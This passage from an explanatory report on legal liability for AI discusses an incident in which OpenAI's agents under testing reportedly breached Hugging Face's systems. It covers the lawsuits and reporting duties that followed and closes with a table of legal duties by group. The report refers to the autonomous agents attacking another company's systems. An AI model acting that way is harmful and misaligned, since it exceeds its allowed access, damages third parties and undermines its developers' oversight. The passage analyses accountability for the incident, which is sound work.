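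The nonprofit must also show that it was itself injured, and it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public. Hugging Face could make a much simpler claim for its own losses, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent", The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. Instead of suing, he asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit 100 million dollars' worth of computing power to cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A victim that works closely with AI developers may have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with them. But if victims don't sue, the natural pacing that Biilmann hopes for depends on governments and nonprofits.

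Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly alleging that it had made false claims about safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the suits cite the Hugging Face attack and that Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. Florida has asked a court to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. If Florida succeeded, a state court would be setting OpenAI's pace of development, while rivals would be free to continue.

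The engineers who ran the tests had no personal duty under the AI Act or SB 53 to report the attack to a public authority, though whistleblower laws protect some employees who do. The engineers could be liable for hacking if they knowingly caused the attack. OpenAI's investors had no duties either, unless one personally did something wrong, such as demanding that the tests resume despite a known danger.

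Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, also had duties. Under EU data-protection law, a company that discovers a breach of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agents reached Europeans' personal data, Hugging Face may have had less time to report the attack than SB 53 would have given OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts.

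### Legal duties by group

Lawmakers have mostly placed duties on those who make AI, sell it or use it at work. Those who only fund AI or use it at home have very few duties, and the UN and OECD standards for investors are voluntary.

| Group | Duties before any harm | When they may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Document models. For the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and publish and follow a safety plan | If a product is defective, if they were careless, or if a regulator fines them |
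| Businesses that build AI into products | For high-risk uses in the EU, manage risks and allow for human supervision (from December 2027 or August 2028) | If a product is defective or they were careless |
| Businesses that use AI at work | For high-risk uses in the EU, follow instructions, supervise and keep records (same dates) | If they used it carelessly, or modified a product that then did harm |
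| Executives and employees | Almost none of their own, since the duties fall on the company | If they personally directed or took part in a wrong |
| Investors | None under these AI laws | If they knowingly gave real help to a wrong or committed one themselves |
| Private users | None under these AI laws | If they harmed someone through their own misuse |
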